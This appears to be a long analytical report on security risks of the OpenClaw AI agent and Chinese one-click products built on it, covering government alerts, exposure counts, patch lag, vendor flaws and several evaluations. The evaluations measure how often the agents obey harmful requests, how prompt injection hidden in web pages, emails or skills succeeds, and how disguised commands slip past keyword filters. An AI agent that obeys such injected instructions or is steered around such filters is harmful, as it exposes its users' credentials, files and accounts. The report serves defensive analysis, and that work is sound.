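The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had warned on 5 February that some OpenClaw installations with default or improper settings were highly vulnerable to attack. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issued the best-known alert on the evening of 10 March. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) gives CNCERT's description of the default security configuration as "extremely fragile", while The Hacker News (2026) gives it as "inherently weak". CNCERT warned that an attacker who found any way in could easily take full control. The dangers it listed included hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and the agent misreading an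 order and deleting important email.

The phrase describes the sandbox and approval prompts, both off by default, more accurately than it describes gateway access, which OpenClaw's developers had tightened by late February.

An alert of 13 March from a centre under the Ministry of Public Security nevertheless described default installations as open to any outside address, with no authentication for remote access. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) gives no version number for these installations. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, attributes the open network setting to older versions. The alert may therefore have described old copies, or settings that a distributor or installer had changed. Users of a one-click product would have had trouble telling whether the alert applied to them, because their distributor had chosen the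 relevant default.

MIIT's vulnerability database published more practical advice on 11 March, the "six dos and six don'ts", after consulting agent providers and security companies. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces the text. MIIT told users to:

- install the latest official version, and avoid third-party mirrors and old releases;
- keep the agent off the public internet;
- grant the fewest permissions possible, and require confirmation before it deletes files, sends data or changes the system;
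- read a skill's code before installing it;
- avoid unknown websites and untrusted documents;
- install patches, follow security notices and keep detailed logs.

Much of this advice repeats OpenClaw's recommended baseline, so Chinese users who had never seen the onboarding screen could now get a similar warning from their government. The advice on confirmations goes further than OpenClaw's defaults.

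Some of the advice was hard to follow with a one-click product. The Chinese word for "mirror" in the first item, 镜像, is also the usual word for a cloud provider's system image, so a strict reader might conclude that the advice ruled out many of the products on sale. Moonshot asks Android users to wait for its adapted update rather than upgrade OpenClaw themselves, because a new version might be incompatible with the app. An agent that searches the web for news every morning, one of Moonshot's suggested uses, can't avoid unfamiliar websites. Most people who chose a product because it required no coding can't read a skill's code.

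On 10 March, CNCERT noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation, but it addressed its advice to institutions and individual users. On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China published guidelines that also covered distributors. The two bodies called on cloud providers to assess security, strengthen the basic protection of their servers and build in safeguards. They advised individuals to use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, and to keep OpenClaw away from everyday work computers and sensitive personal data. Moonshot's advice to use a spare phone fits these guidelines well, while QClaw fits them only if the buyer has a second computer.

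### Grants for developers, limits for state employees

Local governments were offering subsidies for OpenClaw projects at the same time. The high-tech zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in computing vouchers, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026). Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry. Reports about Shenzhen's Longgang district give different maximums because they describe different grants: 2 million yuan for contributing important code, 4 million for demonstration projects and 10 million for companies with a single owner.

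The limits applied mainly to the state sector. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report of 11 March that officials had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. The Wire China goes further, describing this as a ban on employees deploying it. Bank employees told Liao and Chen that their banks' internal networks strictly restricted such agents, although some brokerages were trying them out for research and reports. Huanqiu reproduces a notice advising industrial companies that, in principle, they should not give OpenClaw system-level permissions.

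These policies conflict less than they seem to, because the grants went to developers and companies, while the restrictions kept the software away from state secrets and bank networks. Neither was aimed at people who installed QClaw at home, such as retirees, who had no IT department to help them. The public notices were written for these users but reached only those who followed the news.

Nine days after Volcano Engine launched ArkClaw, TechNode's *ByteDance issues internal OpenClaw security rules, launches ByteClaw* (2026) reported that ByteDance's security team had warned employees about five risks, including prompt injection and malicious plugins. The team told them to keep such tools out of core production systems and to prefer ByteClaw, an internal service built on the enterprise version of ArkClaw, with central control over logins and permissions. Employees got a warning and a safer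 configuration together, which is about what OpenClaw's developers had asked for.

### Why the counts of exposed installations differ

Warnings about OpenClaw often quote the number of installations that anyone on the internet can reach. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* gives a February 2026 figure of more than 135,000, which it attributes to the security-rating company SecurityScorecard. Shanghai Jian Qiao University gives more than 340,000 worldwide, citing only "public security monitoring data", with no date or named source.

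Growth may explain part of the difference. Traffic to OpenClaw from Chinese addresses rose by 1,436% in a month during the March boom, according to Li and colleagues. But the counting method can matter just as much. Researchers usually make these counts by sending requests to a very large number of internet addresses and checking which replies look like OpenClaw. If they check only OpenClaw's usual port (the numbered channel it listens on), they miss anyone who chose another. If they add up results from several weeks, they can count a server more than once when its address changes, and they include servers that have since been shut down. A single-day scan avoids both of these problems and gives a lower figure.

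"Exposed" can also describe both a gateway that is reachable from the internet but requires a strong credential and a much less safe one that lets anybody in. A count of gateways that respond includes both, and neither university says which meaning it uses. The larger figure is therefore weak evidence that the problem more than doubled, and neither figure is a count of agents that attackers have taken over.

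Both figures also leave out most users of the one-click products. Internet scans don't detect desktop agents that accept connections only from their own machine, and hosted agents are behind their provider's login, so a million QClaw users could add almost nothing to the total. Those users can still be harmed by prompt injection. A search for OpenClaw gateways also misses computers exposed through other software. Liao and Chen relay a developer's social media story about a friend who used OpenClaw to write code and left his browser open to the internet through a remote-desktop program. Days later, fraudulent charges reportedly used up nearly all of his credit card limit.

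### The notices by August

In August, Moonshot still offered Kimi Claw for the cloud, desktop computers and Android. Late that month, the Android welcome screen still showed Kimi's risk notice, but Kimi's *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud* still had none. The cloud version kept Kimi K2.6 as its default model after K3 had appeared. To switch models, cloud users had to run commands and check a configuration file, although Moonshot had introduced the product as free of terminal commands.

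Tencent changed its safety warnings between June and August. In June, *Understanding the Risks* told users that anyone with access to their linked chat account could trigger actions on their computer. It also said that the safety layer flagged deleted files, sent messages and financial transactions, but was "not foolproof". By August, the safety page had a fuller table of permissions, which now included recording everything on the screen. But it had replaced the plain warning about linked accounts with a remark that messaging apps are a "potential attack surface". It described the safety layer as "designed to flag" malicious instructions and attempts to exploit flaws, and no longer said that deletions or payments would be flagged.

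The August page also states that once a user clicks "allow", QClaw acts within that permission without asking for confirmation each time. In the April agreement, skipping confirmations was a separate mode that the user had to turn on. Only the description may have changed, not how the app works. But a beginner who reads the August page should assume that one click on "allow" covers every later deletion in that folder.

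## Attack tests on OpenClaw and five products built on it

Launch pages and contracts show what distributors told their users, but not how an agent responds to harmful requests. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the same 205 harmful requests to OpenClaw and to five one-click products built on it. The products were QClaw, Kimi Claw, MaxClaw, ArkClaw and AutoClaw, which is Zhipu AI's desktop edition of OpenClaw. The results came out in April, when most of these products were only weeks old.

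The requests fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from scouting a network through stealing passwords to destroying data. The categories come largely from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The success rate is the share of requests that the agent carried out.

| Product | Requests carried out, of 205 | Overall rate | Backbone model |
|---|---|---|---|
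| OpenClaw | 40 | 19.4% | GPT-5.4 mini |
| AutoClaw | 102 | 49.5% | GLM-4.6V |
| QClaw | 113 | 54.9% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Kimi Claw | 84 | 40.8% | Kimi K2.5 |
| MaxClaw | 33 | 16.0% | Not named |
| ArkClaw | 61 | 29.6% | Not named |

The counts are sums of the figures in the study's category tables. The study's overall percentages fit a total of 206 requests, but its text and category tables give 205. This discrepancy changes no rate by more than 0.3 percentage points.

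The table's last column is the main reason to doubt that four of the five distributors made OpenClaw more dangerous, or that Tencent nearly tripled the risk, as a quick reading suggests.

### Different backbone models

The *backbone model* is the language model that an agent program calls to decide what to do. If the model refuses a request, the attack usually fails, whichever program called it. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in OpenClaw itself, without any distributor's changes, and the share of attacks that failed ranged from 17% to 83%. That range is wider than the gap between MaxClaw and QClaw.

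QClaw's result of 54.9% is especially hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4, but their description of the product lists models from the Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen families. They presumably connected Claude themselves, and if so, few of QClaw's million users had the setup they tested.

The tests also ran on different machines. The recorded examples are mostly Windows commands for AutoClaw and mostly Linux commands for the other products, and MaxClaw and ArkClaw run on their makers' cloud servers. An attack can fail simply because the machine lacks a program it needs.

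### Kimi K2.5 in both OpenClaw and Kimi Claw

Wang and colleagues also ran OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model in Kimi Claw, to allow a fairer comparison. With this model, OpenClaw carried out 50 of the 205 requests, while Kimi Claw carried out 84. Using the same model therefore reduces the gap between the two products from 44 requests in the first table to 34.

| Category | Requests | OpenClaw | Kimi Claw |
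|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to other machines | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Running malicious commands | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Acquiring resources for an attack | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploring the machine and its network | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| All 13 categories | 205 | 50 | 84 |

The study highlights two of these categories. The rate for moving to other machines is 8.3% in OpenClaw and 66.7% in Kimi Claw, and the rate for acquiring resources is 14.3% in OpenClaw and 57.1% in Kimi Claw. These percentages are less precise than they look, because one different answer would change either of the first two by eight points.

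If both programs were equally likely to comply, a gap as wide as 1 out of 12 against 8 out of 12 would still appear by chance in about one comparison in a hundred, and a gap as wide as 2 out of 14 against 8 out of 14 in about one in twenty. Either gap would be fair evidence if the testers had picked that category beforehand, but one or two such gaps are much less surprising among 13 categories.

The evidence for the overall gap is stronger. Kimi Claw complied more often in ten categories, equally often in one and less often in two. The overall difference is 17 points, give or take about nine by a standard calculation. The true uncertainty is larger, since some requests are variations on the same trick. The study reports a little over 1,200 rounds of testing, or roughly one attempt per request and product, and a model may well answer differently the next time.

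The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that Kimi Claw as Moonshot delivered it was more compliant than OpenClaw as the testers had set it up. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper use of tools, better persistence in long tasks and looser controls while the agent runs. These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by switching each factor on and off. Moonshot's server might also have had more software installed, or given the agent more permissions, than the testers' own machine.

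A newer study, *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), makes a large effect of this kind more believable. It ran four models in OpenClaw and in two separately written agents, Nanobot and Hermes, and repeated each of 128 cases three times. In every case the user asked for something harmless, while a file, message or other material in the task contained a hostile instruction. With the model GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw and 12.6% of the time in Nanobot. This shows that the program around a model can change the attack success rate about fourfold, but Nanobot isn't repackaged OpenClaw, so it doesn't show the effect of distributors' changes to upstream code.

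### What counted as a successful attack

Many of the requests that Wang and colleagues counted as attacks are routine administrative tasks. One attack counted as successful against MaxClaw when it listed the services running on its server. Another counted against AutoClaw when it printed four short test messages in a row, which was recorded as running malicious commands. In another attack recorded as successful, AutoClaw first asked for permission to make a connection, so an attack could count as successful even when the confirmation prompt worked.

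Requests to scout out or explore a system make up about a fifth of the test, but they account for 21 of the 33 successful attacks on MaxClaw and 26 of the 40 on OpenClaw. The study treats these requests as preparation for worse ones, which is reasonable if an intruder is giving the orders. However, OpenClaw's developers built it for one trusted operator. If that operator asks which programs are using the network, the agent ought to answer, because refusing would make it less useful and hardly any safer.

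QClaw's results are harder to dismiss in the more serious categories, where it carried out 12 of the 14 requests to obtain credentials and 12 of the 15 to send data out. This suggests that someone with access to a user's linked chat account could take a lot, at least with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, which makes it more regrettable that Tencent later softened its warning about linked accounts.

The scores don't depend on what the products told their users. QClaw's agent would have obeyed the same requests even if Tencent had printed OpenClaw's original warning on every screen, so the test cannot show that losing a warning made anyone less safe. It also recorded no harm to real users and didn't cover flaws in the products' code, which are the subject of 360's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026). The test does indicate how much users need to be told, because the more readily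 an agent obeys, the more it matters who can send it messages.

### Protection that distributors may have added

MaxClaw had the lowest rate of successful attacks, and it carried out no request in five of the 13 categories, including moving to other machines and sending data out. This is a counterexample to the idea that repackaging always makes an agent less safe. It doesn't show that MiniMax improved on OpenClaw, because the difference between MaxClaw's 33 successful attacks and OpenClaw's 40 could easily be due to chance.

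The model may also explain why MaxClaw was safer. The study doesn't name the model MaxClaw used, but MiniMax normally supplies its own. When Bai and colleagues compared six models in OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 had the lowest attack rate, at 31.2%. M3 is newer than the model MaxClaw used in the spring, so this is only weak evidence. If the model did make MaxClaw safer, its users benefited from a choice MiniMax made for them, which is an advantage of a one-click product.

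Kimi Claw has a safeguard that is easier to identify. Kimi's website checks each user message against a list of forbidden terms, such as the locations of sensitive system files. If it finds one, it displays "Message sending failed" and doesn't pass the message to OpenClaw.

The filter may have helped. Kimi Claw did better than OpenClaw with the same model at protecting credentials and at preventing data from leaving, the two categories where forbidden terms seem most likely to appear. But the difference was only two requests in one category and three in the other, and nobody repeated the test with the filter off. Wang and colleagues expect fixed word lists to fail against disguised requests, and in their tests of OpenClaw the model decoded disguised commands and planned to carry them out.

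The filter also covers only part of the risk described in OpenClaw's warning. It checks what the user types, but a prompt injection usually arrives later, in a web page or email the agent opens. The error message looks like a network fault, so a user whose request touches a dangerous file learns nothing about the danger and may rephrase the request.

The study credits Tencent with protecting QClaw effectively when the agent uses its tools, reporting that only 17 of 84 attacks succeeded at that stage. But the category figures for that stage add up to 47 of 84, or 56%. The 17 is correct for MaxClaw, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong table. The study also praises AutoClaw's protection at this stage, but the calculation leaves out 29 requests to explore the system, 22 of which AutoClaw carried out. Including them raises AutoClaw's attack success rate from 24% to 42%. Tencent does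 run QClaw inside a security sandbox, but these figures are not evidence that the sandbox stopped the attacks.

### Eleven defences in OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw

Some developers have repackaged OpenClaw mainly to make it safer. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes it as a wrapper that runs an unmodified OpenClaw in a container, isolated from the rest of the computer and unable to change its own configuration. NemoClaw therefore builds in the sandbox that OpenClaw advises people to use. SeClaw, from the group SaFoLab, is a slimmed-down variant of OpenClaw with more built-in checks.

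In June, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the two with OpenClaw in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They ran 406 tasks on each product with the same five models, which avoids the main weakness of the April study. In every task the user is honest, and the threat comes from a malicious add-on, a hostile document, tampered memory or settings, or an ordinary request that leads the agent to expose a password. They planted fake passwords in the agent's files and then searched nine places where these might leak, including outgoing messages and log files. Searching for leaks comes closer to measuring harm than counting how often an agent complies.

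They also listed 11 defences, mostly adapted from long-established computer security, and checked which ones each product had. The last column shows how many percentage points lower attack success was on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, for the tasks that each defence should stop.

| Defence | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed skills, to prove who published them | None | None | None | – |
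| Sandbox for skills | None | Partial | Partial | Not given |
| Limits on the files and tools each skill may use | Partial | Partial | Partial | 28 |
| Scan of a skill's code and text before use | None | None | Partial | 66 |
| Check for tampering with the agent's memory | None | None | Partial | 1 |
| Settings that the agent can't change | None | None | None | – |
| Detection of passwords in the agent's output | Partial | Partial | Partial | 12 |
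| Separation of unrelated tasks | None | None | Partial | 14 |
| Password store that the model can't read | None | None | None | – |
| Filter for instructions in outside text | None | None | Partial | 6 |
| Rule that only the user's instructions count | None | None | Partial | 9 |

No product has a complete defence. SeClaw has eight partial ones, two of which had little effect. The check on the agent's memory made almost no difference, although a distributor could truthfully list it as a feature. The testers didn't switch the defences on one at a time, so the last column reflects every difference between the two products.

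#### A sandbox around the whole agent

Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded in 53.5% of tasks on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. NemoClaw is meant to add protection, but its rate was only 1.8 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, had found no advantage for NemoClaw in April. They hid hostile content in skill files, emails or web pages, and the agent came across it after more than 40 turns of normal work. When both products ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 45.8% on NemoClaw. With 120 scenarios, the six-point difference could easily be chance, so it is no reason to think that NVIDIA made the agent worse.

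This is probably because a sandbox can't stop the agent from misusing access that its task requires. In Wei and colleagues' test, for example, an attack succeeds if the attacker's false figures end up in an email that the agent drafts for the user. The agent is supposed to write that email, so the sandbox doesn't block it. NemoClaw may still protect files elsewhere on the computer, such as family photos, but neither test examined this much.

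#### Safer partly by doing less

SeClaw's lead is much larger, but some of it comes from missing features. On OpenClaw and NemoClaw, a malicious plugin bundled with a skill succeeded every time, whichever model was in use, because the plugin runs inside the gateway, where the model can't refuse it. SeClaw doesn't load such plugins, so all 20 of these attacks failed. Another six failed because they depended on changing settings that SeClaw doesn't have.

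Leaving out those 26 tasks gives a fairer picture of SeClaw's active defences. On the remaining 380 tasks, SeClaw's average rate rises to about 37%, while OpenClaw's falls to between 50% and 52%. The gap shrinks from nearly 19 points to between 13 and 15, which is still substantial.

Niu and colleagues call the missing features a trade-off between usefulness and security. Somebody who only wants their inbox sorted loses nothing by using SeClaw, but it can't serve as a safer substitute for somebody who chose OpenClaw for its plugins.

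#### Results that depend on the model

The averages hide large differences between models. SeClaw cut the attack rate with GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 21.9%. It made almost no difference with Claude Opus 4.6, because that model's attack rate on OpenClaw was already about 22%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall rate barely changed, but the success rate of attacks through instructions hidden in documents rose from 58% to 71%.

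Niu and colleagues trace part of this to how SeClaw sends notifications. On OpenClaw, the model writes the notification as free text and can leave a password out. SeClaw gives the model a form with required fields, so a model that omitted the password on OpenClaw may fill it in. GPT-5.4 benefited from the change because it had been leaking passwords in its free text, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had mostly been leaving them out.

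A distributor that tests its safeguards with one model therefore can't assume that they work with another. This is a problem for Tencent, which assigns models in QClaw partly according to availability, and for any product that lets users connect their own models.

### OpenClaw's advice to choose the strongest model

One-click products mostly dropped this advice. The newer results show that the choice matters a great deal, but that the advice was too vague to guide it reliably.

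In OpenClaw, Bai and colleagues measured attack rates from 31.2% with MiniMax M3 to 80.9% with Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 also completed 97% of the users' legitimate tasks, more than any of the other five models. Someone who took "strongest" to mean best at completing tasks would have picked the model that attackers could manipulate most easily.

Spotting an attack didn't reliably prevent it either. MiniMax M3 pointed out a specific risk in 98% of runs, yet nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded. GLM-5.2 did so in 92% of runs, and more than half of the attacks succeeded. Users therefore can't assume that an agent has stopped just because it mentions something suspicious.

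Kimi K2.6 was also the default model in the cloud version of Kimi Claw in August, and most people who chose the product to avoid using a terminal will have kept the default. The 80.9% comes from tests on OpenClaw, and Moonshot's filter might lower it somewhat in Kimi Claw.

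## Old code and added features inside OpenClaw-based products

A flaw in the software around the model can let an attacker in even if the agent refuses every harmful request. The Vulnerability Research Institute of Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, used a purpose-built AI agent to search for such flaws in OpenClaw and ten related products. It confirmed 23 and published the results on 19 May 2026. Seven were in Nanobot, four in OpenClaw itself, and one or two in each of the other nine products. 360 rated two of the flaws critical, ten high and eleven medium. Both critical flaws were in CoPaw and let an attacker run commands remotely.

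These counts don't show which products are safer, because 360 doesn't state which versions it examined or how long its agent spent on each product, and a longer search usually finds more.

Some of the ten products, like QClaw and AutoClaw, contain OpenClaw's code. Others, like Nanobot, are rewrites, whose developers borrowed OpenClaw's ideas but wrote their own program. A product that contains the code has all of OpenClaw's flaws until the maker updates the copy, while a rewrite starts without them. 360 doesn't sort the full list this way, but it describes seven cases, which it calls Claw1 to Claw7 to avoid helping attackers. The first three contain OpenClaw's code and the other four are rewrites.

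### More than 535 upstream advisories

OpenClaw's developers had published more than 535 security advisories by 11 May, according to 360. Two other counts are similar. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports 470 from 31 January to 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports 602 from 31 January to 15 May, which is about six a day in both cases.

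360 blames adding features faster than protections and the project's heavy use of AI-written code. That may well be right, but the total number of advisories also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. A single coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* links the later growth to a maturing disclosure process and a wider group of researchers.

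Many of the advisories also concern the same mistake. OpenClaw examined a command's text to decide whether to allow it, and researchers kept finding other ways to write forbidden commands. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) started from one such advisory and found three similar cases elsewhere in OpenClaw.

If a company ships an older copy of OpenClaw, the long public list of fixed flaws shows anyone who reads it where the company's product is weak. Someone at the company has to read roughly six new entries a day to keep up. The list is less of a concern for people who run the latest version, because they already have the fixes.

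### How a fixed flaw stays in a new product

The delay between an upstream fix and its arrival in a downstream product is the *patch lag*. It builds up in steps:

1. The maker picks a version of OpenClaw and puts a copy of it in the installer.
2. OpenClaw's developers fix a flaw in a later version and publish an advisory, sometimes weeks after the fix.
3. Someone at the maker notices the advisory and checks whether the product's copy has the flaw.
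4. Engineers merge the fix, or replace the whole copy, and adapt their own changes to it.
5. They test the product again, because the new code may break something.
6. They ship an update, and users install it.

360's Claw1, a product for companies, had stopped somewhere between steps 2 and 6. Its latest release at the time still contained a known flaw in OpenClaw's *canvas*, the part that displays content the agent has prepared for the user. After one person had logged in, the gateway admitted anyone else whose traffic came from the same private network address. Computers in an office often share an address, so an outsider on the office network could see what the agent was showing an employee. 360 describes the result as control of the entire system, but the upstream advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), describes access only to the canvas.

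OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software. Its records, together with Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), show how slowly news of this flaw spread. (Zero Day Initiative is a programme of the security company Trend Micro that passes researchers' findings to developers.)

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Zero Day Initiative reports the flaw to OpenClaw's developers, who fix it in version 2026.2.19 |
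| 4 March | GitHub's advisory appears and names the fixed version |
| 30 March | Zero Day Initiative publishes its own advisory |
| 11 April | OSV publishes the flaw's entry from CVE, the standard international catalogue |

The version number, which is a date, suggests that the fix came out at about the time of the report. A maker that followed OpenClaw's advisories on GitHub could have known about it by 4 March, but one that relied on the CVE catalogue would have waited until April, seven weeks after the fix. Even then, it might have been misled by the entry in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29056 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026), last updated on 19 April, which states that there is no information about a fixed version.

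It is unclear how late Claw1's maker was, because 360 does not say when it ran its test. 360 published the audit three months after the fix, so the lag at the time of the test was at most about three months and may have been only a few weeks.

#### No early notice

According to 360, makers of such products often have no way of getting a warning in advance. Whoever finds a flaw normally tells the upstream developers in private, and both keep quiet until the fix is ready. Distributors outside that arrangement learn of the flaw only when the public does. With open-source software, attackers can learn of it even earlier, because the fix is visible in the public code. The canvas fix was public for almost two weeks before GitHub's advisory, and during that time an attacker could have worked out the flaw by reading the code changes.

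Automatic alerts may also miss OpenClaw when a maker bundles it as a finished program inside its own installer.

#### Customised copies

A maker that has changed OpenClaw a lot can't simply swap in the new version. If it has rewritten the login so that customers can use their company accounts, an upstream fix to the login code may no longer fit, and an engineer has to work out by hand whether the rewritten part has the same flaw. Taking the whole new version also brings in every other change, and some of those can break the product. For example, when OpenClaw's developers made the gateway refuse connections without a credential, a product whose own interface connected without one would have stopped working.

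360 also says that deep customisation can cause compatibility problems, which further delay security fixes. Moonshot's request that Android users wait for its adapted update comes from this problem too. Some of the delay is sensible, since an untested update to an agent that can delete files is also risky. But *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of flaws that needed several patches, found that carrying a fix over to other versions or projects often causes substantial delays, during which attackers can look for the same flaw in unpatched copies.

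### What is known about the length of the delay

No published study appears to have timed patch lag across OpenClaw-based products, so 360's example could be typical or unusually bad, but version numbers give some idea of how far behind other products are. The Nixpkgs security tracker, which helps the packagers of the Linux distribution NixOS follow known flaws, lists a flaw in versions of OpenClaw before 2026.6.9 that let a user get around its authorisation checks. Alibaba Cloud's image contains version 2026.5.19, so it would have this flaw unless Alibaba Cloud added the fix itself. Even fairly recent copies can have known flaws. In June, when 2026.6.10 was the newest release, the security company Snyk's page *openclaw@2026.5.3* already listed several in a version from early May.

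Such records need careful reading. The same Nixpkgs security tracker's entry for the canvas flaw, *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability*, was still marked "untriaged" more than five months after it was created, meaning that nobody had recorded a decision about it. The packagers may have moved to a fixed version long before without updating the entry.

Better measurements exist for related kinds of software. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products that isolate code written by AI. One of them, Arrakis, was pinned to a version of a component that lacked two fixes rated critical or high, while another, Daytona, was fully up to date in its standard installation. Makers of similar products can therefore differ widely in how long they take to adopt fixes. But Daytona's standard settings turned off some Linux protections, so a customer who looked only at patches would have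 overestimated its security.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. For five known flaws, the researchers later rechecked the servers whose version was too old to have the fix. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded at the same address. Another 30% to 65% had vanished, though some of these may have upgraded and come back under a new address. Meanwhile, between 882 and 1,796 new servers appeared with versions that were already out of date.

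Ollama isn't an agent, and the people who leave it open to the internet are probably not its most careful users. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that releasing an update is enough when users have to install it themselves. Phone makers face a similar chain of steps, and *Aftershock* (2026) measured a median of 181 days for Linux kernel fixes to reach Google's Pixel phones.

An out-of-date component does not always cause harm, because the product may never use the faulty part. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks designed to trigger 52 known flaws in their open-source components, one task for each flaw. In 51 cases the flaw affected security, for example by letting the agent read an off-limits file. In 32 of those, the effect reached the text the model reads next, so it could influence what the agent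 did afterwards. The researchers chose inputs that would trigger the flaws, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### New features that upstream's advice doesn't cover

A maker that applied every upstream fix within a day could still ship an unsafe product, because makers usually add their own features. 360 examined five typical products and found that they generally used OpenClaw as the engine and built new functions around it.

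Claw2's maker let the agent control a web browser through a small helper program, which ran on the user's computer and accepted commands without checking who sent them. A hostile web page could send it commands because the page ran in the user's browser, on the same computer. The page could then take over the agent's browser, steal a login credential and get into the user's account. The maker presumably thought the helper was safe because only programs on the same computer could reach it.

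Claw3 had two such problems. Its email add-on saved attachments without checking their names, so a malicious email could overwrite important system files. Its search function, like Claw2's helper, accepted requests from web pages, which allowed a hostile page to search the user's files and read the results.

OpenClaw's security guide can't protect users from flaws in features that a product's maker adds. A user could approve every contact, keep the gateway closed to the network and install each upstream fix, and would still be at risk from Claw2's helper, which gave attackers a separate way in. Upstream advisories wouldn't mention the helper either. Only the maker can warn about a feature it added, and it has the least reason to do so for the features that sell the product.

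### Rewrites that repeated OpenClaw's mistakes

Rewriting an agent from scratch removes the old code, but the new developers still have to solve the same problems. The agent fetches web pages, saves files received through chat apps and runs commands, and each of these needs checks that are easy to get slightly wrong.

Claw4's developers wrote a filter to stop the agent from fetching pages from the user's internal network on a stranger's orders, but it missed some unusual ways of writing an address. OpenClaw's developers had made the same mistake and had published several advisories about it. Claw5 didn't properly check the names of files it saved from the workplace app Feishu, so a file could end up outside the agent's folder. OpenClaw had once mishandled file names in a similar way.

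360's examples don't prove its conclusion that the shared design makes such errors inevitable. Both mistakes are very common in ordinary web software, and 360 chose the cases. A simpler explanation is that developers who rewrite a project lose its record of past flaws along with its code. Claw4's developers could have tested for the flaws in OpenClaw's old advisories, but no one sends those advisories to a project that contains none of the code.

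Some developers of rewrites tried to improve on OpenClaw but made new mistakes. To connect to Claw6, a user enters a six-digit code, and the program blocks anyone who guesses too often. However, it identified visitors by information they supplied themselves, so an attacker could pose as many different visitors and keep guessing. This mainly threatens copies that are open to the internet. Claw7 scans every add-on before it runs, but its developers forgot that users can also restore files from a backup, so a malicious backup could replace an add-on that had already passed the scan.

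OpenClaw itself had a flaw much like Claw7's. OpenClaw checked whether the user had approved a script, but not whether the script had changed since, so an attacker could replace its contents after approval.

### The private key in 360's own installer

360 released its own one-click version of OpenClaw, called Security Lobster (also translated as Security Claw), on 14 March 2026. By the next day, people who had opened the installer were reporting that it contained a private key for the product's web domain, myclaw.360.cn. A website proves its identity with a public certificate and a matching private key, which only the owner should have. Anyone who had this key and could redirect a user's traffic could pose as any site under that domain, and might then read what the user sent or deliver a false update.

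The first reports of the exposed key were mostly screenshots. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed on 18 March that the key matched the certificate. DomainTools also found that a new certificate with a new key had appeared on 16 March, which suggests that 360 reacted quickly. DomainTools thinks the most likely cause was a mistake in packaging the installer. It did not establish whether 360's servers had ever used the old certificate or whether anyone had misused the key.

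360 gave a similar explanation. It told Sina Technology that the leak was an oversight in the release process, according to GMT8 Press' *360 responded to the "Security lobster" private key leakage*. The company said that the certificate was used only for communication between programs on the user's own computer, and that accounts and passwords were not at risk. DomainTools assumed from other reports, without testing it, that the product used the domain to reach 360's servers. If 360 is right, the danger to the product's traffic was small. However, the certificate was valid for every address under the domain until 360 had it revoked.

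Revocation didn't take effect everywhere at once. *360 Shipped Its Wildcard TLS Private Key Inside a Public Installer*, by the blogger Vonng, reports that a check on the evening of 16 March still showed the certificate as good after its status had changed to revoked. Three servers that should have agreed were returning different results.

According to Vonng, the key was in a folder inside the bundled copy of OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers had nothing to do with it. Repackaging adds a step in which someone assembles files for public release, and even a security company that has shipped software for years can get that step wrong.

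### 360's interest in the audit

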